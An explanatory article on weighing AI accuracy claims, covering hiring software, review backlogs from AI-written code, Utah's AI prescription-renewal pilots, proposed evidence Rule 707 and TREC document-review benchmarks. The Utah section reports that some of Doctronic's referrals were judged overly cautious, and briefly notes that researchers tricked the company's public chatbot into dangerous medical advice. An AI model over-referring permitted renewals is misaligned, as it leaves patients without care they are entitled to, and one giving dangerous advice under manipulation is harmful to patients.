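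The software rejected 12% of the 300 strong applicants in the trial, but given the margin of error, its true rejection rate for such applicants could be about 16%. At that rate, the second option would cost $181,000, still less than using the recruiters. The trial itself would cost about $24,000 if the recruiters and the technicians each read 3,000 CVs at $4 a reading, so it could pay for itself in the first year.

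The choice between sampling and rereading depends on the $400 assigned to rejecting a strong applicant. If that cost is above about $870, rereading every rejection is cheaper. The company's own loss may well be lower than $870, but the $400 leaves out the applicant's loss, and a company that counts only its own costs will delegate more than if it counted everyone's.

Expected loss is also the same whether 120 mistakes are scattered or all involve the same kind of person. If most of the rejected strong applicants had career breaks, the total would be unchanged, but the software would have shut out one group. So the company should apply its limits for each group before it compares totals. Similarly, the hospital might refuse any option that misses more emergencies than its nurses do, however much money it saves.

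### When output outruns review

The rule assumes that the company will keep up the oversight it planned. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests to study a software company where review fell behind. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their monthly merged pull requests within a year.

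Output did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month for the average active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same month and could attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to adopting and using the AI tools. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 for everyone at once, and may or may not have been due to AI.

The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have gamed the target by splitting up their work. But the count doesn't measure what the extra code was worth.

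Meanwhile, the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Together, the drop in human review and the growth in output imply that the number of pull requests per developer that no other person had reviewed rose from about 2 a month to about 14.

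The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, since developers would have had to undo a lot of broken code. The researchers also found no sign that AI-written changes needed more follow-up bug fixes than usual.

But a revert happens only when someone notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. The revert share doesn't capture undiscovered security holes, service failures, or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. It can also stay flat while the number of reverts grows. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests rose by a factor of 1.8. And if fewer people read the code, some faults will take longer to find.

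So the flat share supports continuing to use AI at this company, but only weakly supports dropping human review. The researchers advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

Once a system is in use, people usually check a sample of its decisions. Utah's prescription pilots, for example, loosen review in stages. A clean sample can be much less reassuring than it looks. If reviewers check a random share of decisions and recognise every error they see, then:

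chance of seeing no errors = (1 − share reviewed)^(number of errors)

If there are 10 harmful errors and reviewers check a random 10% of decisions, the chance of missing all 10 is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, assuming reviewers recognise every error they see. If they recognise only half, it rises to about 60%. Even perfect reviewers would have to check about 26% of decisions to cut it to 5%. Where one error can do serious harm, the hospital should therefore review all of the riskiest cases and a random sample of the rest.

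The company should also decide beforehand when it would suspend the software. Its 10% sample will include about 800 rejected applications a year, of which about 12 should be from strong applicants, or 3 per quarter. If the software got worse and rejected twice as many strong applicants, reviewers would find about 6 per quarter. A rule to suspend the software after 6 in one quarter would catch that decline in about 55% of quarters and raise a false alarm in about 8%. A larger sample would improve both rates, but each additional CV would cost $4.

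A company can withdraw the software only if somebody has the authority to switch it off and people can take over its work. A company that dismisses all its recruiters will find it very hard to suspend the software in the middle of a hiring round. Companies should also keep rejected applications, so that recruiters can review those rejected since the software last passed a check and contact people it wrongly turned away.

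### New versions

The trial measured one version of the software, with particular instructions and settings. A new version can have a better average and still make new mistakes. In the CV experiment, Llama 3.3 70B was newer and much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, yet picked the better of two close candidates less often, mainly because it declined to choose. A company that switched from the smaller model to the larger one would have sent recruiters far more undecided cases than it had planned for.

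Rerunning the trial takes little work, because the technicians have already graded the 3,000 applications. The company should look first at the applications for which the two versions give different results. It should add new applications each time, in case the vendor has tuned the software to the old ones or the job has changed. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates so that the company knows when to retest.

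A failed trial also goes out of date. AI agents improved quickly at freelance projects, so a company that rejected AI software last year has good reason to try it again.

### Legal duties on accuracy and testing

The EU's AI Act classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Article 9 requires developers to test such systems against measures and thresholds that they set in advance. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must declare in the instructions for use. Neither article sets a minimum figure.

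These duties don't apply yet, because the part of the Act that contains them has been postponed, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). It adds that the delay leaves time to publish technical standards, and that developers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. Once the duties apply, buyers will get an official accuracy figure, but they will still need to find out whether it holds for their own applicants.

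In the United States, the main federal guidance, memorandum M-25-21, covers government agencies, not private employers. The White House budget office (OMB) issued it in April 2025. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must run tests that reflect expected real-world outcomes. If it can't inspect the model, it can run its own cases through the system and observe the answers. The agency must also compare the system's expected benefits with the existing process and consider the effects of not using AI, much as the expected-loss rule does.

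Afterwards, the agency has to monitor the system, offer people a human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and plan to reassess the system after significant modifications, which OMB defines as changes that make earlier evaluations misleading. If a system doesn't comply, the agency must safely stop using it. Small, short pilots are exempt if a senior official approves them.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance records for 90 high-impact systems and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Energy had relabelled its two deployed high-impact systems as not high-impact, so the requirements no longer applied to them. Several large departments, including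 Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

A second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers purchases of language models and expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. According to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*, agencies must ask vendors for documentation that includes benchmark scores for accuracy and bias. Those scores can help an agency choose what to test, but they do not replace the tests in the first memorandum.

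Federal hiring may no longer be subject to those tests. M-25-21 lists pre-employment screening among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. But FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OPM advised agencies that AI used to evaluate applicants generally isn't high-impact. OPM reasons that the AI isn't a principal basis for the decision when an official independently reviews the data and logic behind its output before adopting it.

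Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects that a tool that summarises and recommends candidates can strongly affect who gets the job and still escape the safeguards. OPM's argument holds only if officials review the output independently. An agency that skips the testing won't know how often its officials catch a wrong recommendation.

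## Utah's AI prescription pilots, from a 99.2% match to permission to renew

Doctronic runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service that connects its users with doctors. In 2025, it asked Utah to let its AI renew prescriptions, which state law reserves for licensed professionals. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive such rules if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. Doctronic's proposal cites a study in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The proposal became part of the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although the title includes the word "draft", all parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

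The score seems to have helped the pilot win approval. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that the study's data "also impressed" Utah's Department of Commerce, the office's parent agency. The state says several medical professionals also reviewed the pilot before launch, so the score wasn't the only basis for the decision. In January 2026, the department announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) as the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI legally take part in renewal decisions.

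Before Utah lets the AI renew prescriptions without a doctor checking first, it needs to know that the AI will very rarely renew a drug that the patient should stop, change or have a blood test for. The test that produced the 99.2% match did not measure how often the AI makes this mistake.

### The study behind the number

*Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor* (Hayat, Kudrautsau et al., 2025) used 500 consecutive urgent-care telehealth visits from the first week of March 2025. Each patient first chatted with Doctronic, which wrote a note with at least four possible diagnoses and a plan for tests and treatment. A clinician then saw the patient by video and wrote a second note. GPT-4 compared the two notes.

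| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Treatment plans compatible | 496 of 500 (99.2%) |
| At least one of the AI's top four diagnoses matched the clinician's | 477 of 500 (95.4%) |
| The AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's | 405 of 500 (81%) |
| Average similarity of the two notes | 6.1 out of 10 |

All of these measure agreement. Hayat and colleagues, who all own shares in Doctronic, acknowledge that their findings "show agreement, not accuracy". They didn't follow up the patients to see whether the plans worked.

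They nevertheless call the compatibility of the plans their primary safety measure. In the instructions, which they published in full, they asked GPT-4 only whether the two plans were consistent with each other, not whether either was safe.

### What counted as a match

GPT-4 had to accept two plans as consistent if the core approach was similar, even if the drugs and doses differed. For example, ibuprofen three times a day matches naproxen twice a day. A plan that starts with a test matches one that goes straight to treatment, as long as both end in the same treatment, and a one-sentence plan can match a long one.

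These rules are reasonable for urgent care, where two good doctors might well choose different painkillers. But they make mismatches rare, and they leave out what matters in a renewal, which is whether this patient should stay on this drug at this dose.

The similarity score of 6.1 also suggests that two notes could differ quite a lot and still match on treatment. On the scale GPT-4 used, 4 to 6 means moderate differences in emphasis, phrasing or the symptoms included, and 7 to 9 means the notes are clinically very close. The score doesn't contradict the 99.2%, because it measures how a doctor would understand the patient's condition, not treatment.

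In 19 cases, the AI's plan matched the clinician's even though none of its four diagnoses did. Hayat and colleagues attribute this partly to vague notes, in which the clinician wrote down a symptom instead of a diagnosis. Many minor infections also need much the same treatment.

How a study counts agreement can matter more than the quality of the AI. Hayat and colleagues cite a study of another company's system at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, in which the AI and the clinicians agreed in only 56.8% of 461 virtual visits. Experts still rated the AI's recommendations as optimal more often than the clinicians' (77.1% against 67.1%). The 99.2% and 56.8% rates aren't comparable, so a buyer who used them to choose between the two systems could easily choose the worse one.

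GPT-4's role as the judge is a smaller worry. Hayat and colleagues don't name the models behind Doctronic, so GPT-4 may have favored its own output, although it was checking for consistency rather than choosing a winner. People checked a random sample of its comparisons, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it.

### Clinicians who had already read the AI's plan

The clinicians received the AI's note before each visit and could use it as they liked. This is probably the most serious problem with the 99.2% match rate, because the clinician's plan was supposed to be an independent standard for judging the AI's plan.

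One published example involves a 41-year-old woman with a sore throat. The clinician's plan reads, in part, "Reviewed plan of care from intake with patient". The intake is apparently Doctronic's own note, so GPT-4 was partly comparing the AI's plan with itself. In such a case, a match means the clinician didn't object to the AI's plan. That has some value, but a clinician who hadn't seen the plan might have written a different one.

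The AI's chat could also miss relevant facts. In the same visit, the clinician learned that the patient's daughter had just been diagnosed with strep throat, and decided to treat the patient for it. Doctronic's note doesn't mention the daughter. GPT-4 counted the two plans as consistent, even though Doctronic's note ranked a viral infection first and advised an antibiotic only if a test confirmed strep.

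Hayat and colleagues acknowledge that the notes may have biased the clinicians and recommend testing clinicians who haven't seen them. If researchers gave the notes to only a random half of the clinicians, the difference in agreement between the halves would show how much of the 99.2% agreement came from clinicians reading the AI's answer first.

### The physician who reviewed the disagreements

A single physician reviewed 97 pairs of notes whose first diagnoses didn't match, according to GPT-4. (The 405 matches should leave 95 pairs, and the paper doesn't explain the other two.) The physician preferred the AI's note in 35 cases and the clinician's in 9, considered the diagnoses the same in 36, and couldn't decide in 17.

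Doctronic's proposal to Utah includes the AI's 36.1% from this review but not the clinicians' 9.3%. The physician could tell from the writing style which notes were the AI's, and nobody else checked the verdicts.

The review suggests that 81% is too low. If the 36 diagnoses really were the same, the AI and the clinicians agreed on the first diagnosis in about 88% of visits. But the review left out the pairs that already matched, which would contain any mistakes the AI and the clinician shared. Its finding of no potentially harmful errors in the AI's notes therefore covers only about a fifth of the visits.

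### From sore throats to repeat prescriptions

This study would have been weak evidence about renewals even if it had no flaws. The most common diagnoses were sinusitis, influenza and bronchitis. High blood pressure was the main diagnosis in 9 of the 500 visits and an underactive thyroid in 5. About half of the patients had at least two chronic conditions, but most had come about something else.

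A patient with a sore throat has a new problem and usually describes it, but one who wants more blood pressure tablets may feel fine while the tablets damage their kidneys. The AI has to check whether anything has changed since a doctor last chose the drug, and sometimes a blood test is the only way to find out.

In other ways, renewals are easier. The AI doesn't have to make a diagnosis or choose a drug, and it can refer anything unusual to a doctor. The study didn't test renewals, so its score doesn't show whether the AI would do better or worse on them than on urgent care.

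### What the agreement allows

The agreement covers 192 drugs, from vitamins and hay fever tablets to antidepressants, birth control and blood thinners. The AI may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or the pill bottle. The AI checks the prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. The patient can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist can refer a renewal back to a doctor.

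Doctors' oversight loosens in three phases. The original thresholds were:

| Phase | Cases | Review by a physician |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Accounts of the first threshold differ because the state changed it. The signed agreement set it at 250 patients, regardless of which medications they take. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions within that group and only with the office's approval. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will review at least 2,250 renewals before the whole list reaches phase two.

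The new rule is much better. Only five of the 192 drugs are blood thinners or similar drugs that prevent clots, so under the old rule the first 250 patients might have included hardly anyone who took one. An AI that was good at renewing hay fever tablets could have earned permission to renew drugs that can cause fatal bleeding. But even 250 renewals without an error would be consistent with a true error rate of about 1%.

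The agreement also sets no minimum score for the things Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI. The state can end the pilot at any time or refuse to let it advance, but it will have to decide what is good enough after seeing the results.

### The first five months

Utah published the first five months of data in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information (TechTarget gives the example of a laboratory result), and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal in 97% of cases.

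The AI referred the remaining 28% of requests to a doctor. Physicians thought 69% of these referrals were appropriate and 31% were overly cautious.

It would be a mistake to read these figures as a fall from 99.2%, because they answer different questions:

| Figure | Question | Who judged |
|---|---|---|
| 99.2% | Are the AI's and the clinician's urgent-care plans compatible? | GPT-4 |
| 91% | Is the renewal that the AI recommends appropriate? | One Doctronic physician |
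| 97% | Does at least one of two physicians think so? | One or two Doctronic physicians |
| 69% | Was the AI right to refer the patient to a doctor? | A physician |

The new figures are far more relevant to the decision because they come from real renewal requests. They also look less impressive when combined. Out of 100 requests, the first physician would agree with about 66 of the 72 renewals and 19 of the 28 referrals, or about 85 of the AI's decisions.

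The 97% is biased in the AI's favor because only the disputed renewals got a second opinion, and a second physician might also have objected to some that the first accepted. In the disputed cases, the second physician sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time, so some of the first physicians' requests for more information may have been unnecessary. But the second physician also wanted more information in about a third of these cases, compared with the 9% or so expected if the requests were just a matter of taste. Unless the second physicians were deferring to their colleagues, the AI had probably missed something worth knowing in some of these cases.

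Two physicians would therefore want more information about roughly 2 of every 100 requests before accepting a renewal that the AI would have issued. At that rate, 10,000 requests would include about 216 such renewals. In phase three, when doctors review 10% of renewals, about 194 of those 216 would reach a pharmacy without a doctor's review.

Most of the disagreements might do no harm. After about three months, the state reported that nobody had told it of a serious safety incident. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had analysed the disagreements and rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", which is reassuring, but the ratings are the company's own.

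So did the reviewers, who also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the physician would probably not learn of it either. The reviewers questioned 9% of the renewals, so they didn't approve everything, but that figure doesn't show what share of the AI's mistakes they caught.

The state has begun an independent review. Its outside physicians should decide whether to renew before they see the AI's recommendation, and should speak to some of the patients. It would also help to include fictional patients with known problems, such as a new drug that interacts with the one being renewed, and to follow real patients for a few months. The state could then compare the AI with the way patients get renewals now. The published figures don't include this comparison.

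Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026) says the results look "very reasonable" and quotes the state's view that too much caution is welcome in a new system. That view is fair, because a needless referral takes a doctor a few minutes, while a wrong renewal can put someone in hospital.

Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. That should reduce needless referrals, which were 9 in every 100 requests, but the AI may also start renewing some of the 19 in every 100 that physicians agreed it should refer. The figures from the first five months would not apply to the new version, so the company should have to repeat the review.

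### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on licensing doctors, asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Its chair, Alan Smith, says members found out from the news, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The board also argued that patients need contact with a physician so that they don't "remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years", as quoted in Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026).

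The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials pointed out that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal. They also listed the limits on drugs, the referral rules and the requirement that patients regularly see a physician, in person or by telehealth. They invited the board to review the concordance and referral rates with them.

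That is a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but not to the board's main worry, which is what happens when doctors stop checking renewals beforehand. Concordance rates don't resolve that worry either, because the AI and the reviewer would still be in agreement if both renewed a drug that stopped being the best choice a year ago.

In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians similarly argued that concordance rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It added that a refill request can be a chance to notice a worsening condition. A doctor who approves the request from a queue may miss that chance too, so the strength of this argument depends on how carefully doctors handle renewals now.

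Security is a separate issue. Researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into giving dangerous advice, though Utah's system has some safeguards that the public one lacks.

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, published in JAMA Health Forum in March, takes a position between the two sides. Stanford's 2026 summary of the article calls the pilot's safeguards meaningful. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the article also highlights the limited evidence before launch and the need for independent evaluation.

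The state has since given doctors a larger role. It set up a working group with the board and an advisory network that includes clinicians.

### Renewing without the patient's records

The main medical dispute is about health records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but not their recent blood tests, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether Doctronic should have to obtain the full record before renewing a prescription.

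The office concedes that records matter most in the long-term care of chronic conditions, which is the pilot's purpose. But it argues that ordinary care also often falls short of that standard. Doctors covering for a colleague approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met, and Utah's pharmacists can already give emergency refills based on their own records.

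The office also worries about access, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Many of them may have no record that Doctronic could retrieve, and going without medication can be more dangerous than an imperfect renewal. The office therefore recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and that it document why patients decline.

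The office is right to compare the AI with ordinary care rather than with a perfect doctor. However, two of its supporting arguments are weak. The first is its claim that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the office itself mentions kidney tests as relevant, and chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug for which it proposes to require a blood test.

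The second is that a physician reviews every renewal in phase one. The physician relies on the information the AI has gathered, so they may not see an abnormal test result either. In phase two, physicians no longer review renewals before the prescription goes out, and the missing records would matter more.

The office's proposals for particular drugs are more convincing, because a single rule for the whole list can't treat a blood thinner differently from a hay fever tablet. Before renewing any of three blood thinners, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and refer anyone who answered yes. Patients would also need current laboratory results, start with a 30-day supply and have to see a physician after about 90 days. Doctronic has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

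The memorandum also covers liability. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wants Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and lift the limit for renewals under the pilot. Doctronic should be able to accept these changes if it expects its AI to match doctors 99.2% of the time.

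### Legion and the problem with pass marks

Utah's later agreements do set pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion Health's pilot for renewing some psychiatric drugs requires a physician to agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements. The required agreement rate rises to more than 99% for the next 1,000 requests, which a physician reviews afterwards.

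Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fail that test. Legion's cases may be more clear-cut, because its AI has to refer anyone with signs of suicidal thoughts, mania or severe side effects. But a doctor judged by another doctor might fail the test too. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides, officials told the Medical Licensing Board that Doctronic's reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which may mean that two doctors agree on only about nine renewals in ten.

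An AI could still pass if its cases were easy or its reviewers accepted whatever it recommended. Lowering the required rate of overall agreement and setting a separate limit on dangerous errors would make it easier for an AI to pass by making good recommendations, and harder for it to pass because reviewers deferred to it.

### Nolla's acne pilot and the other new pilots

Utah's agreement with Nolla Health comes closer to this. Its pilot began in October 2026 and goes beyond renewals, because the AI can diagnose acne and issue a first prescription. But the possible harm is much smaller, because the AI can prescribe only mild topical treatments and must turn away or refer anyone who is under 18, is pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne.

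The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes three stages:

1. Two independent physicians approve every prescription before it goes to the pharmacy.
2. Physicians review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. To reach this stage, the AI needs at least 95% agreement across hundreds of cases and must not have missed a single "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that rules out treatment.
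3. Physicians check at least 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a reported adverse event or a clinical disagreement.

The hard-stop rule is the best part of the design, since one missed pregnancy matters more than several disagreements about which cream to use. But only patients who should trigger a hard stop can test the rule, and even hundreds of cases may include few of them. Nolla could add invented patients who should trigger one.

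The agreement also requires any severe adverse event or critical system failure to be reported to the regulators within 24 hours. Physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription before it goes out.

Two other companies have joined the program. August AI is piloting prescription renewals, and Expect Fitness offers symptom screening and physical therapy exercises, which *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) describes as postpartum care. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The state had asked the Medical Licensing Board for help with about 40 further proposals, and new ones will also go to outside evaluators for clinical and technical checks.

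Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and any extension requires a new decision from the state. ABC News reported in July that doctors were still reviewing all of the company's renewals and that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. Under the revised rule, the state doesn't have to decide for all the drugs at once. It could let the AI renew hay fever tablets without prior review and keep requiring a doctor's approval for blood thinners until the independent review has enough cases to judge them.

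## Weighing an accuracy figure offered to a court

Utah can wait for more cases before making its decision about blood thinners, but a trial judge usually has less time. When one side wants to use a machine's conclusion as evidence, the judge has to decide whether the machine's stated accuracy justifies letting the jury hear that conclusion.

### What US courts ask of experts

In federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. The side offering an expert must show that each of four things is more likely than not: the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case.

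In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that a judge might consider whether a method can be and has been tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, what its known or potential error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether specialists generally accept it. The Court meant these factors as a flexible guide and set no maximum error rate.

A claim of 97% accuracy answers only one of those questions, and only in part, because it doesn't separate the kinds of error. If a program matches the signature on a cheque to a defendant's, the defendant needs to know how often it wrongly matches signatures by different people.

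### The proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but it is less clear what happens when no expert testifies. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, gives the example of face recognition evidence from a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). In an abstract reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives a starker example: no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator.

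The committee responded by proposing a new Rule 707. The first version would have applied the four requirements of Rule 702 to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, if the same evidence would have to meet them when a witness gave it. UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707* quotes an exception for "basic scientific instruments". Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting.

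LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association called the proposed rule on machine-generated evidence redundant because existing rules already handle sophisticated computer analysis. WLF (2026), a legal advocacy group, objected that "machine-generated evidence" taken literally would include a computer printout. Other critics feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to offer AI output without a human expert. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor, replied that "the status quo already allows this" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

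People also disagree about whether the problem exists yet. One witness, whose statement is in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026), searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer the conclusions of generative AI without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts are already receiving AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Both could be right, because the witness searched only for generative AI, which leaves out older software such as face recognition, and a search of case law misses evidence that nobody challenged.

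In May 2026, the committee revised the rule instead of adopting it. The new draft covers "artificial intelligence", requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate.

Under this draft, then, a test result could occasionally take the place of an expert. The draft note tells judges what to ask about such a result:

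- Do the training data represent the population involved in the case?
- Did the validation take place in circumstances sufficiently similar to the case?
- Has anyone independent of the developer evaluated the system, and can the opponent get access to it?
- Does the system keep records that let someone reproduce or audit the output?
- Has the opponent received enough information about how and why the process works?

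The note is stricter about systems that nobody can explain. A judge should usually find that their reliability hasn't been established, but an expert may overcome this by describing how the system was trained and showing, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. Few people can explain in detail how a large AI model reached a particular answer, so the judge's finding would often depend on the quality of the validation studies.

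Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned to have technology experts examine the draft in the autumn. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the committee met in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. So as of December 2026, judges still have to work with the existing rules.

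Bellin looks for a solution in hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine software.

### A benchmark for document review

The clearest early case of a benchmark helping to win a court's trust involved document review in US civil lawsuits, where each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A large company may have millions of emails, and lawyers traditionally read them one by one. In technology-assisted review, lawyers read a small share of the documents, and software uses their decisions to find or classify the rest.

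Recall and precision both matter here. Recall, another word for sensitivity, is the share of all relevant documents that a review finds. Precision is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant, like the share of the hospital's alarms that were true.

People are bad at judging the recall of their own searches. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes an older study by Blair and Maron in which paralegals searched until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but had found only 20%.

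NIST runs an annual Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) where teams test search methods on shared collections. Its Legal Track, which began in 2006, simulated requests for documents in a lawsuit. In 2009 the organisers used 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron, and lawyers wrote a fictional complaint with seven document requests. Teams could combine software and human reading however they liked.

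To score the teams, law students and professional reviewers read a sample of about 7,000 documents for each request. Teams could appeal any decision in the sample, and a senior lawyer assigned to that request decided the appeals. The decisions after appeals became the reference standard. Grossman and Cormack also scored the human reviewers' first decisions against this standard to estimate how the reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

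They compared these reviewers with two teams: H5, a San Francisco company, and the University of Waterloo.

| Request | Recall: with software | Recall: manual | Precision: with software | Precision: manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting standard | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
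| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and betting on it | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The teams' lead in average precision was far too large to be chance, but their lead in average recall was not statistically significant. They got these results after people had read, on average, only 1.9% of the collection.

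The first row is a good reason to distrust the word "accuracy" in this field. The published figures imply that about 2,500 documents were relevant to that request, and that the law students would have selected about 38,000, nearly all of them wrongly. Because almost everything in the collection was irrelevant, they would still have classified about 96% of it correctly, and software that selected nothing would have been 99.7% accurate.

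Some of the human mistakes were hard to excuse. One professional reviewer judged an email irrelevant even though its writer planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. and the request was about destroying documents. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that the reviewers had missed on two of the requests and considered only 4% debatable.

### How far the comparison went

Grossman and Cormack had an interest in the outcome. Both helped to coordinate the Legal Track, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry. They also chose the two teams, out of eleven, that seemed most likely to show that software could beat manual review. This choice was fair because they wanted to refute the belief that reading everything is always best, and a few good counterexamples can do that. But a law firm that bought a different product couldn't assume that the product would do as well.

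An accuracy figure also depends on which answers are counted as correct. In a study by Roitblat and colleagues, one team of human reviewers had 77.1% recall when a senior lawyer settled disagreements between the reviewing teams. The same decisions had 48.8% recall when measured against the documents that the company had originally handed over.

TREC dealt with this better than most vendors could, because the organisers applied one standard to everybody and an outside lawyer settled appeals. Its documents and requests also resembled those of a real case. But the scores measured performance on Enron's emails, not on the emails a judge would be dealing with.

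### *Da Silva Moore* and checking in the case itself

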